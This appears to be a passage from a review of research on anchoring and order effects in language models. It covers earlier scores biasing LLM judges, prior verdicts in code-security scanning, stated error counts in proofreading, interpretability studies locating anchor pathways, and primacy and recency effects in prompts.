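The researchers had eight models grade 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt contained no history. Another said that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, drawn at random from the range below 4. The text never changed, so the history carried no information about its quality, but nothing in the prompt revealed this. The researchers ran each combination 100 times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 192,000 attempted gradings.

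Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included the full history, with uncertainty intervals that excluded zero. The eighth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no clear change. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed fell by 22 percentage points, and the share that GPT-4.1 passed fell by 14.

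The drop measures the effect of the whole block of history, not the number alone. The researchers did not test a version with the same layout and an irrelevant number. Every earlier score was also failing, so the history always implied that a previous judge had rejected the text. A judge that responded only to that implication would produce the same average drop as one drawn toward the number.

If the size of the earlier score mattered, a 1.0 should lower the new score more than a 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on a piece of creative writing. The average grade was 5.00 without any history, 4.80 with the note about revision and 4.36 with the full history. The probability that the grade began with a 5 fell from 0.93 to almost zero, whichever earlier score the prompt contained. They read this as a threshold effect. But the model probably often used decimals, since the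 average was 4.36, and we can't tell from the first digit whether those decimals followed the earlier score.

In a separate test, GPT-4.1's grade for a summary did rise with the earlier score, by about 0.27 points for each extra point, which corresponds to an anchoring index of 0.27.

The researchers used that summary to test two remedies. In the first, they used a form of chain of thought, telling the model to analyse each grading criterion step by step before giving a score. In the second, they warned the model to disregard earlier scores and revision history.

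| Prompt | Grade without history | Grade with history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither step-by-step analysis nor the warning reduced the drop. Step-by-step analysis seems to have made it larger, but this was because the model graded the summary more generously without the history. The grade with the history hardly changed. With the warning, the new grade no longer rose with the earlier one, but the drop was slightly larger than with the standard prompt. This suggests that the model had stopped using the earlier number but still treated the text as one that had failed. The evidence comes from a single summary and a single model.

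A second experiment used 441 messages from a compliance system that sorts them into three classes, with human labels as the standard. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw only the message and 11.3% when the prompt also contained the wrong label. The older classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly. When the researchers inserted a wrong label for these, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

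The warning worked better on the 219 messages with an inserted label. Accuracy with the warning was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was present. With step-by-step analysis, the wrong label still lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, and accuracy was lower than with the standard prompt both with and without the label.

These figures show how much wrong labels lowered accuracy, but they do not establish that GPT-4.1 relied on the labels too much. Without any earlier label, it classified 48 of the first group and 167 of the second correctly, or about 49% of all 441 messages. The older classifier was about as accurate, at roughly 50%. Giving some weight to the labels of an equally reliable classifier is reasonable, and it would probably have helped on the 219 messages if the prompt had contained their original, correct labels. The experiment did not test this.

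### Earlier verdicts on program code

Security tools that use language models to look for flaws in code often include the results of an earlier scan in the prompt. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 harmless counterparts. The explicit anchor was a statement that an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE. A milder version was a statement that the code had or had not passed its security checks.

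The table gives the change, in percentage points, when an unfavourable earlier result replaces a favourable one. The detection rate is the share of vulnerable code that the model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless code that it flags.

| Model | Detection, explicit | False alarms, explicit | Detection, mild | False alarms, mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +40.9 | +44.6 | +20.4 | +18.9 |
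| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 | +10.1 | +12.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +27.7 | +24.4 | +9.7 | +8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25.4 | +20.3 | +16.6 | +21.8 |
| Llama 4 | +9.2 | +9.3 | +9.7 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +5.3 | +7.8 | +16.1 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9.4 | −13.5 | +21.6 | +22.3 |

Six models followed the earlier verdict in both versions. GPT 5.2 moved away from the explicit verdict. Compared with a neutral prompt, the word VULNERABLE lowered its detection rate by 9 points, while SAFE raised it by only 0.25. Mistral moved away from the explicit verdict and toward the mild one. The same reversal appeared in Java and Python code, so it is unlikely to be specific to one dataset. Averaging over the eight models would partly cancel these opposite reactions and make the verdict's influence look smaller than it is.

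Detection and false alarms rose and fell almost together, so the models became more or less willing to flag code without getting better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code. They were already poor at this. Across the conditions, between 49% and 55% of the code they flagged was vulnerable, which is close to guessing because half the code in the collection was vulnerable. As with the invented quantities, the models had little knowledge of their own to weigh against a verdict in the prompt. Anchors also had more influence on judgments about flaws that require following a program's logic (an average shift of 16.8 points) than on those about flaws with a recognisable surface pattern (10.5 points).

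Shahriar and colleagues argue that the rise in false alarms shows bias, because a closer look at harmless code would find nothing wrong. This argument is only partly convincing, because a reviewer who trusts a scanner should be quicker to flag doubtful code after a warning. That will produce more false alarms whenever the warnings are unrelated to whether the code is harmless, as in this experiment.

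Their better evidence is that models often justified a new verdict by citing a flaw that did not exist. The clearest count comes from a related test that varied the code's stated author instead of the earlier verdict. When the prompt credited the code to a security expert, GPT 5.2 newly flagged nine vulnerable samples but correctly identified the flaw in only two. The prompts limited explanations to ten words, which may have left the models little room to reason before they answered.

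### Stated error counts

Outside experiments with invented quantities, the strongest effects come from a proofreading task. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) used 123 four-sentence passages, each with three to seven language errors. One prompt gave the model an error count two higher than the true number and another gave a count two lower, so the stated counts differed by four.

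Dividing the change in the reported count by four gives the standard anchoring index. It is 0.94 for GPT-4o, 0.90 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.82 for GPT-5.4. It is about 0.05 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 0.04 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Yang also reports an Anchoring Sensitivity Index, which takes the difference between each reported count and the one the model gave without a stated number, then divides it by the true count. GPT-5.4 is the most sensitive model on this index, scoring 1.93 for the low count against 0.75 for GPT-4o. It reported about seven errors too many when the prompt gave no number, so any stated count near the truth moved it a long way. On the standard index, GPT-4o scores higher than GPT-5.4. The two indexes measure different things, so a ranking of models can depend on which one a researcher picks.

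The models mostly changed the number of errors they reported without finding more of the real ones. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when given no count. When told there were six, it reported the same error and added five false ones, including nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. In a related test on 83 passages, telling the models the true count raised their counting score by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised their score for correcting the right words by only 0.04.

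This may not be anchoring in the usual sense. Telling a model that a text has exactly six errors and asking it to find them is close to ordering it to list six. Yang acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish anchoring from obedience or simple copying. Gemini's small shifts are also hard to interpret, because both Gemini models reported too few errors in every condition, and whatever caused that may also have led them to ignore the stated count.

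### Conflicts between the experiments

The three applied experiments all keep the text or code the same and add a number or verdict that is unrelated to the truth or deliberately wrong, which the prompt presents as genuine. They measure how far a model relies on such information and how much damage this does when the information is false. They can't show how much reliance would be best, because they lack a matching test in which the information is usually right.

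Susceptibility to anchoring does not seem to be fixed for a given model. Llama 3.3 was among the least affected judges, with an average shift of 0.03 points on a five-point scale, but it reacted more than any other model to explicit verdicts on code. GPT-5.4 adopted stated error counts almost completely, while the slightly older GPT-5.2 moved away from a verdict that code was vulnerable. Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted weakly to explicit verdicts, but the milder wording changed its false-alarm rate by 16 points. Claude models reacted strongly in all three applied experiments, though these used different versions of Claude and very different tasks.

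Differences in knowledge explain some of this. Anchors typically had no effect where gpt-oss-120B knew the answer, and large effects where models had little information to base an answer on. But knowledge alone cannot explain why GPT 5.2's detection rate fell after an explicit warning, or why Mistral's reaction reversed when the wording became milder, since each model presumably knew as much about the code in one condition as in the other.

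The evidence on model size is similarly mixed. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) found weaker anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, but Lou and Sun found that it persisted in stronger GPT models. Among the Llama judges, the 3B model shifted most and the 8B model least, with the 70B model in between.

Some of the disagreement may come from the experimenters' own choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) counts 2,430 versions of a single anchoring experiment, produced by varying the models, instructions, anchor distances, ways of presenting the anchor, questions and rules for outliers.

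## How an anchor acts inside the network, and which models resist it

An anchor changes a model's answer less when the model already strongly favours one answer, even if that answer is wrong. Owusu and Feldman found this pattern in six open models. Other researchers have found that the places where an anchor acts inside such models differ between model families. These locations do not explain why the models learned to use irrelevant numbers.

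### Confidence protects right and wrong answers alike

The six models are three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The base version was trained only to predict text, the instruction-tuned version was trained further to follow requests, and the distilled version was trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model. Developers call training after the base stage post-training.

Owusu and Feldman used 50 estimation questions with fixed candidate answers and computed the probability of each candidate with and without an anchor. Their measure of confidence is the highest probability that any candidate has without an anchor. To measure the anchor's effect, they used the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that moves from some candidates to others:

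TVD = ½ Σᵢ |P(yᵢ | anchor) − P(yᵢ | no anchor)|

The more confident a model was, the less an anchor shifted its probabilities. Confidently wrong models resisted anchors as well as accurate ones did. Post-training changed the strength of the link between confidence and resistance. High anchors had more effect than low ones.

To see why confidence would have this effect, suppose the candidates are 20, 50 and 80, and a high anchor triples the weight of 80 relative to the other two. Before the anchor, one model is undecided and the other gives 50 a probability of 0.80.

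| Model | 20 | 50 | 80 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, no anchor | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50 |
| Undecided, high anchor | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 62 |
| Confident, no anchor | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 50 |
| Confident, high anchor | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 55 |

The anchor multiplies the candidate's weight by the same factor in both models, but it moves 0.27 of the probability in the undecided model and 0.15 in the confident one. In general, multiplying a candidate's weight by k changes its probability from p to kp / (1 + (k − 1)p). If a model gives some other answer a probability of 0.99, p is at most 0.01, so even tripling the candidate's weight adds less than 0.02 to its probability.

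This formula does not include the true answer, so the arithmetic of probabilities could explain both why confident models resist the anchor and why their resistance does not depend on accuracy. The anchor may therefore push confident models as strongly as unsure ones. Comparing changes in odds instead of changes in probability would test this.

Total variation distance also ignores direction. Owusu and Feldman therefore compared it with the percentage change in the average estimate and found a correlation of 0.63, ranging from 0.42 to 0.70 in individual models. The average estimate moved toward the anchor in 82.5% of cases. In the base models, it did so at least 92% of the time for both high and low anchors, but in the instruction-tuned Qwen it moved toward high anchors on 86% of questions and toward low anchors on only 50%, the rate expected by chance. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the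 distance sometimes reflects general instability instead of anchoring. Any change to a prompt can affect an uncertain model more than a confident one, so part of the link with confidence may not be due to anchors.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is a way to find which of a network's internal vectors carry an influence. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) calls it a foundational technique of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how networks compute their outputs. Applied to anchoring, a simple version has four steps:

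1. Run the model on a prompt without an anchor and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on a matching prompt with an anchor and record the answer.
3. Run the anchored prompt again, but replace one vector, such as the one at the anchor's position after layer 10, with the saved vector from the same place.
4. See how far the answer returns to the one without an anchor.

For example, if the estimate is 400 without the anchor, 460 with it and 415 after the replacement, that one vector accounts for 45 points of the anchor's 60-point effect. Researchers repeat the test for other layers and positions.

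*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that the results can change with the choice of prompts, the size of the replaced piece and how the output is measured. *Weight Patching* (2026) adds that a vector can be important at one layer even if that layer's own parameters didn't produce it. An earlier layer may have computed it, and the residual connection then passed it along.

### How shallow the effect is

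Huang and colleagues applied a variant of this method to anchoring. Their dataset, SynAnchors, contains 60 questions with a relevant comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. Another 40 questions include an irrelevant number. In one, a slot machine stops on 114 before the model is asked how much a pelican weighs. Across 11 models, 22% to 61% of the questions produced a clear anchoring effect.

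The internal analysis used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ten questions that had already produced anchoring. The researchers added random noise to selected tokens in the anchored prompt, including the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. They then restored the original vectors and measured how far the answer's probabilities returned to their original values.

Restoring the anchor's vectors helped only before the middle of the network's 32 layers, and it did not clearly help more than restoring those of the subject of the final question. In the two-step questions, the model's own first answer, "Higher" or "Lower", had almost no effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly in the early layers, where the network combines closely related tokens.

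The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because attention may already have copied information about the anchor to later positions by the middle layers. Restoring the vector at the anchor's own position would then change little, even if the copied information still affected the answer. To follow that information, researchers would have to patch later positions one by one, especially the last, where the network produces its answer. Huang and colleagues report results for the end of the prompt only as part of an average over many tokens.

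The noise hides the anchor, but it also makes the surrounding sentence harder for the model to use, and the experiment's measure counts any change in the answer's probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that these tokens affect the answer, but not how much they pull the estimate toward the anchor.

### Pathways for low and high anchors

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used a cleaner comparison. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options each, and put a sentence mentioning a slot machine's number before each question. In the control prompt, they replaced that number with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

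The measure, m, is the score of the correct option minus the score of the option that matches the anchor, before the model converts scores to probabilities. The anchor lowered m on average in every model. Correlations between changes in m and shifts in the average estimate ranged from 0.18 to 0.75.

The researchers then treated the network as a graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and its edges are the paths by which one component's output reaches another. Patching every edge separately would take far too long, so they estimated the effect of patching each one. They multiplied the difference between the edge's values in the control and anchored runs by a gradient, the rate at which m changes with that value. An estimate from a single gradient is accurate only for small changes, so their best method averages gradients at several points between the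 two prompts.

To test a ranking, they kept the top-ranked edges at their control values and gave every other edge its value from the anchored run. If m is 3 in the control run, 1 in the anchored run and 2.6 in this mixed run, the top-ranked edges recover 80% of the gap (1.6 of 2 points). Rankings of edges recovered the gap with a much smaller part of the network than rankings of whole components did. This suggests the anchor's influence depends more on particular connections than on a few biased components.

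Low and high anchors act through much of the same circuitry. The top 5% of edges for low anchors and the top 5% for high anchors overlapped by 66% to 71%. Between the two versions of a model, the overlap was 64% to 66%. The table shows how much of the gap the top 5% recovered when the edges were ranked using the same case, the opposite anchor, or the other version of the model. Random edges recovered almost nothing.

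| Model and anchor tested | Same case | Opposite anchor | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen instruction-tuned, low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama base, low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama instruction-tuned, low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen base, high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen instruction-tuned, high | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama base, high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
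| Llama instruction-tuned, high | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

A value above 1 means the chosen edges raised m beyond its control value. Owusu and colleagues conclude from results like these that instruction tuning keeps the broad structure but changes which edges matter most. The drop from 0.92 to 0.29 in the base Qwen model is the clearest support.

But rankings of so few edges may be unreliable. For low anchors in the instruction-tuned Llama, edges chosen for high anchors recovered 0.81 of the gap, while edges chosen for low anchors recovered only 0.41. In the base Qwen model, edges chosen using the instruction-tuned version and the opposite anchor recovered 0.78, while edges chosen using the base model itself and the matching anchor recovered only 0.29. The poor transfer between versions may therefore partly reflect errors in the rankings. With larger sets of edges, rankings transferred well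 in both directions.

The locations of these edges also suggest that anchoring is not shallow in every model. In both Llama models the important edges start mostly in early layers, which agrees with the SynAnchors result, but in both Qwen models they start mostly in the middle and later layers. Within each model, low and high anchors have almost identical profiles across the layers.

Some of the shared edges may handle multiple-choice questions in general rather than anchoring specifically, because every test required the model to read nine options and choose a letter. Edges from an ordinary multiple-choice task would be a stricter baseline than random edges, which are easy to beat.

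The format also affected the anchoring itself. The instruction-tuned Qwen moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of questions with nine options, but on 2% with two options. Owusu and colleagues note that free-form estimates, which people usually ask for, may work differently.

### What the anchor contributes to each answer

*Anchors in the Machine* studies anchoring through the prompt instead of the network's interior. Its author, Valencia-Clavijo, divided each prompt into four fields: an opening scene ("The spinner stopped at"), a comparison, a request for an estimate, and the number itself. Six small models then scored every answer from 0% to 100%.

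Valencia-Clavijo measured the number's contribution to an answer by computing the answer's log probability with and without the number, for each of the eight combinations of the other fields. The average of the eight differences is the number's Banzhaf value for that answer. Averaging these values over all 101 answers gives one figure for the low anchor and one for the high anchor.

This figure often did not change in line with the estimates. Valencia-Clavijo tested five questions, each with two pairs of anchors. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor raised the average estimate in all ten tests, by 4 to 11 percentage points, but the number's contribution fell in eight of them. In Gemma-2B, raising the anchor from 35 to 90 on one question raised the estimate from 36% to 71%, but the contribution barely changed. In Phi-2, on another question, the contribution rose sharply but the estimate rose by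 only 1.5 points.

The mismatch can arise because averaging over all the answers hides changes in their relative probabilities, which determine the estimate. Suppose there are only three answers, and a high anchor raises the log-probability of 80% by 1, lowers that of 20% by 1 and leaves 50% alone. The average change is zero, but the estimate rises. If the anchor instead raises all three by 1, the average change is 1, but the estimate stays the same because the relative probabilities do. A larger contribution on this measure therefore means that the number made percentage answers more likely in general. Valencia-Clavijo does not claim that the measure identifies an internal mechanism.

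### Architecture or training text

Patching and circuit analysis can show which parts of a trained network carry an anchor's influence, but not why training made the network work this way. The same pathway could exist because the causal mask favours early text, or because an earlier number in human-written text is usually related to a later one.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, address more directly where biases such as anchoring come from. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds. They scored every trained model on 32 biases, including anchoring. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral gave a similar result.

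This points to the first and largest stage of training, but that stage combines a particular text collection with a particular architecture. T5 and OLMo differ in both, since T5 has an encoder without a causal mask and OLMo has no encoder. Llama 2 and Mistral both have the mask, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it could still contribute to a tendency they share. The similarity also concerns all the biases together, so anchoring alone might behave differently.

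Researchers could separate the two causes by training networks of the same design on two kinds of artificial text, one in which earlier numbers help predict later ones and one in which they don't. If anchoring appeared only in networks trained on the first kind, the text would be the likely cause, but if it appeared in both groups, the architecture would be a stronger candidate. Researchers could more simply test the role of order in existing models by moving the slot-machine sentence to the end of the prompt. The mask would then prevent the number from affecting the question's vectors, although the final position could still attend to the number directly.

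## How the order of material in a prompt changes the answer

The simplest way to test whether order matters is to move one item in a prompt and leave everything else in place. If the item's position carries no information, the answer should stay the same. It often changes, though not always in favour of whatever came first.

### One piece of evidence in four positions

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, using results from published biology studies. The models read a hypothesis, for example that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in one line of cancer cells, and then ten short reports of other experiments. One report strongly supported the hypothesis and the other nine were neutral padding. The researchers put the supporting report in position 1, 4, 7 or 10, kept the padding in the same order, and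 asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. They used 256 hypotheses from each of three fields.

The table gives the model's belief when the supporting report came first, minus its average belief for the three later positions. Beliefs are measured in decibans (10 × log₁₀ of the odds), so an increase of one deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. The researchers trained Ibis0 from the open model Qwen3-30B on hypotheses like these. The classifier version of Ibis0 writes no text and computes a probability directly from the vector at the final position.

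| Model | First-position effect (decibans) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 |
| Qwen3, immediate answer | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

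Four of the seven models favoured the first position, two favoured later ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear preference. The effects are all small. The largest would raise a belief of 50% to about 56%, and the shift for Claude Opus 5 would lower it to about 48%.

Writing out a chain of thought before the answer reduced the first-position effect by 0.49 decibans in Qwen3 and by 0.45 in Ibis0. In Ibis0 this turned a slight preference for the first position into a slight preference for later ones. The estimate for Qwen3 is very uncertain (interval −0.96 to −0.01), so the evidence comes mainly from Ibis0. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned before answering, and neither favoured the first position. This is consistent with the other results, but the experiment didn't test these two models without reasoning.

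The classifier, which generates no text, showed the strongest preference for early evidence. Primacy therefore doesn't require autoregressive generation and can arise while the network reads the prompt. However, the classifier was also trained differently from the other two versions, so the lack of written output may not explain why its preference was stronger.

Averages over positions can hide part of the pattern. In the version of Ibis0 that answers immediately, the supporting report had about as much influence in position 10 as in position 1, so it must have had less in the middle. Comparing only the first and last positions would have shown no effect of order in this model.

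### Long lists and several documents

Position can matter far more when a model has to pick one item from a long list. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open models between 5 and 160 candidates, only one of which was correct. In one task, the models had to find the passage that helped answer a question, and in another, the diagnosis that matched a patient's record. The correct candidate was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so a model with no position preference should pick from each fifth of the list about 20% of the time.

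Given a list of 160 candidate diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B picked from the first fifth 81% of the time and from the last fifth 1% of the time. The figures were 69% and 3% for Phi-4-mini, and 46% and 9% for Qwen3-30B.

The models still favoured candidates near the top of the list when Lin and colleagues reversed the labels, giving the first candidate the highest number. A bias towards low numbers therefore can't fully explain the earlier result, in which the early candidates had the lowest labels.

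Prompt length also explains little of the difficulty. Adding up to about 7,500 tokens of irrelevant text changed accuracy by 6.5 points or less on average, and sometimes raised it. By contrast, going from 5 to 160 candidates in the passage task lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 88.0% to 28.7% and Llama's from 95.3% to 62.2%. The models' attention weights did not match their choices. Both mostly chose early candidates, although Phi-4-mini gave more attention to later ones and Llama spread its attention fairly evenly.

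Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's early preference becomes hard to overturn. They first ran each list without the correct answer and noted which wrong candidate scored highest. They then inserted the correct answer at different places. The later they inserted it, the more often the model still chose the wrong candidate, although stronger models recovered slightly when the correct answer was near the end.

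This shows that a late correct answer receives less probability. It doesn't show that the model had settled on the wrong candidate while reading the list, because it answered only at the end. Models may instead fall back on an early candidate when they cannot identify the correct one. That would also explain why the preference grew with the length of the list and was weakest in Qwen3-30B, the most accurate of the three.

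Language models also favor the first document when they summarize several, but less strongly. For *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) collected 40 sets of three news articles about abortion. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders. Ma compared every overview with the three articles using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning.

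The overview was closer to an article when it came first than when the same article came second or third, whatever the article's stance. The differences were between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, and position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in scores. Scores did not differ between second and third place, so there was no sign of a recency effect. Two other measures, one of shared wording and one of whether the article supports the overview's claims, showed no significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

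An overview might describe all three positions fairly and still have a higher BERTScore against the first article because it takes its opening and general vocabulary from that article. To detect a slant, a researcher would have to count the claims the overview includes from each side and examine how it words them.

### Overreacting to the latest number

Recency effects are clear when a model receives results one round at a time. In the newsvendor problem, a classic inventory management exercise, a seller has to order stock before knowing the demand and can't recover the cost of unsold units. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, had three models that are now old (GPT-4, GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model) play it over 15 rounds.

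Each unit sold for 12 francs and cost either 3 or 9. In the basic version, demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The best order is the quantity that covers demand with probability

(price − cost) / price

which gives 225 units at the low cost and 75 at the high one. After every round, the model saw the actual demand and its profit. Because the demand in one round has no bearing on the next, the latest figure should not change the order.

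After the largest misses, GPT-4o moved its order quantity toward the latest demand in 100% of cases when the high-cost condition came first and in 83.3% when the low-cost condition came first. GPT-4 did so in 85.7% and 92.9% of cases, respectively. People in earlier experiments did so in only 16.5% and 37.5%, mainly because they usually left their order quantity unchanged. The pattern was less regular after small misses. With the low-cost condition first, GPT-4o moved away from the latest demand in 83.3% of these cases.

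Liu and colleagues also looked for the opposite effect by changing the cost partway through to see whether habits from the first condition persisted. Their main evidence is that GPT-4 moved toward the latest demand in 77.5% of early rounds at the low cost and 80.0% after the cost rose. But a model that always chases demand would produce the same steady rate whichever condition it began with. With another distribution of demand, GPT-4o's rate fell from 85.7% to 42.9% after the cost changed, and Liu and colleagues count this as persistence too.

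A better test compares orders at the same cost, depending on whether that condition came first or second. Liu and colleagues publish scores from which these orders can be worked out. (They print the formula for the scores upside down, but reading each score as the share of the distance from average demand to the best order reproduces their average orders.)

| Model | Cost | Order when this cost came first | Order when it came second |
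|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 158 | 179 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 180 | 172 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 172 | 179 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 181 | 184 |

GPT-4o ordered more after a condition that rewarded high orders and less after one that rewarded low orders, so its early habits seem to have persisted. GPT-4 showed a small effect at the high cost and none in the expected direction at the low cost. Each figure comes from only ten repetitions with different random demands. The conversation also contained the model's previous orders and its reasons for them, and either could have made the habit persist.

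Liu and colleagues explain both findings by proposing that attention favours early or recent material. They did not test this, and because it fits both primacy and recency, it can't be used to predict which will occur.

### The same points in a different order

A method known to ignore order is a better comparison for learning from a sequence. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked them to predict its height elsewhere. They added the points one by one, starting with the most informative, starting with the least informative, or in random order. They gave the same points to a Gaussian process, a statistical method that starts with a probability distribution over possible curves and updates it by Bayes' rule. The final distribution depends on which points it receives, but not on their order.

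The language models' final predictions and confidence could differ between orders, even though the prompt contained the same points. Their confidence also fell at first and later recovered, reaching its lowest level sooner when the most informative points came first and later when the least informative ones did. The models answered without a chain of thought, the condition in which Igoe and colleagues found more primacy.

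A reasoner who expected a straight line and then sees a bend should become less confident for a while, so the fall in confidence is not in itself an error. A Gaussian process with fixed settings can't become less certain when it meets a surprising point, because it calculates its uncertainty from the points' horizontal positions and ignores their heights. It is harder to justify that the models' final state depends on the order of the points, because the order carried no information about the curve.

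Lei and Cooper also inserted a point that contradicted the others. Accuracy dropped sharply when it appeared and recovered least when it came late, which they attribute to the small number of good points that followed. But if a method ignores order, only the total number of good points matters, not how many come after the bad one. If the totals were equal, their explanation describes a form of recency.

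### When later text changes the meaning of earlier text

In all these experiments, the items mean the same thing wherever they appear. In a garden-path sentence, however, a late word shows readers that they have misunderstood an earlier one. In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", most readers first think that Anna dressed the baby. When they reach "spit", they realise that the baby is the subject of a new clause and that Anna was dressing herself. Psychologists have found that many people still answer yes when asked whether Anna dressed the baby, because they have understood the new reading without fully dropping the old one.

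The same question can be put to a language model. With a comma after "dressed", the sentence is no longer misleading, so a model that answers yes more often without the comma has kept some of its first reading. A low probability for the word "spit" is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model predicted something else at that point. The model may still revise its reading completely afterwards.

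Order also matters in multiple-choice questions, because a passage can change how the options before it should be read. As described earlier, Ok and Lee found that small models did much worse when the passage came after the question and options. To test whether the options' outdated vectors were responsible, they used activation patching to replace those vectors in the middle and later layers with the ones from the passage-first order. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points, out of the 14.72 lost by putting the passage last. So the failure to update the options' vectors accounts for part of the loss, but apparently less than half.

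The models could still access the options when the passage came at the end. When Ok and Lee asked for an exact copy of each option, the models did at least as well in this arrangement as in the better one. But they did not use the passage, as their accuracy was nearly the same as with no passage at all. Recency does not easily explain this, since the passage was the last long piece of text before the answer.

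Ok and Lee also consider whether the gap arises because models see more passages followed by questions during training. They reject this explanation because instruction-tuned models had the same gap as base models, and because showing five examples of the unusual order recovered only 3.1 points. These results make instruction data an unlikely cause, but they don't rule out ordinary training text. Base models learned from that text too, and reading exercises usually put the passage first.

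With a chain of thought, the gap between the arrangements fell from 14.72 points to 7.47. Accuracy fell in both, from 69.26% to 58.11% for the good arrangement and from 54.54% to 50.64% for the bad one, although Ok and Lee describe the change as an improvement of the bad arrangement. The scores with and without a chain of thought come from different scoring methods, so they are not directly comparable. A fairer measure is the gap as a share of the good arrangement's margin over random guessing, which scores 25% with four options. That share fell from 33% to 23%, a smaller relative drop than in the raw gap. For a larger commercial Gemini model, Ok and Lee report that a chain of thought closed 83.4% of the gap.

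### Worked examples and premises

Prompts often include a few worked examples to show the model what to do. Both the order of the examples and their position in the prompt can affect the answers. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, cite a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which reordering the examples changed accuracy by about 15 points in either direction. In their own experiment, Cobbina and Zhou kept five examples in a fixed order and moved them as a block among four positions: the start or end of the system prompt (the general instructions that precede the user's message), and before or after the question in the user's message.

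The block of examples usually worked best near the beginning of the prompt. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, placing it at the start raised accuracy by 18 points over a prompt without examples, averaged over ten open models. Placing it after the question changed more than 30% of the answers in question-answering tasks without improving accuracy.

The cause may be something other than a general preference for early text. When the examples come last, the model encodes the question without access to them, just as Ok and Lee's models encoded the options before the passage. The question also no longer directly precedes the answer. Moving the examples from the system prompt to the user's message changes their role as well as their position, because training teaches models to treat system prompts and user messages differently.

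The effect of premise order in a logic problem depends on how closely it matches the order in which the solver needs the premises. Suppose the premises are "It is raining", "If it rains, the match is off" and "If the match is off, the café closes early". In this order, the solver can apply each premise as soon as it appears. Reversing the premises leaves the problem logically the same, but the solver has to keep track of both rules until the fact appears at the end, then go back to them.

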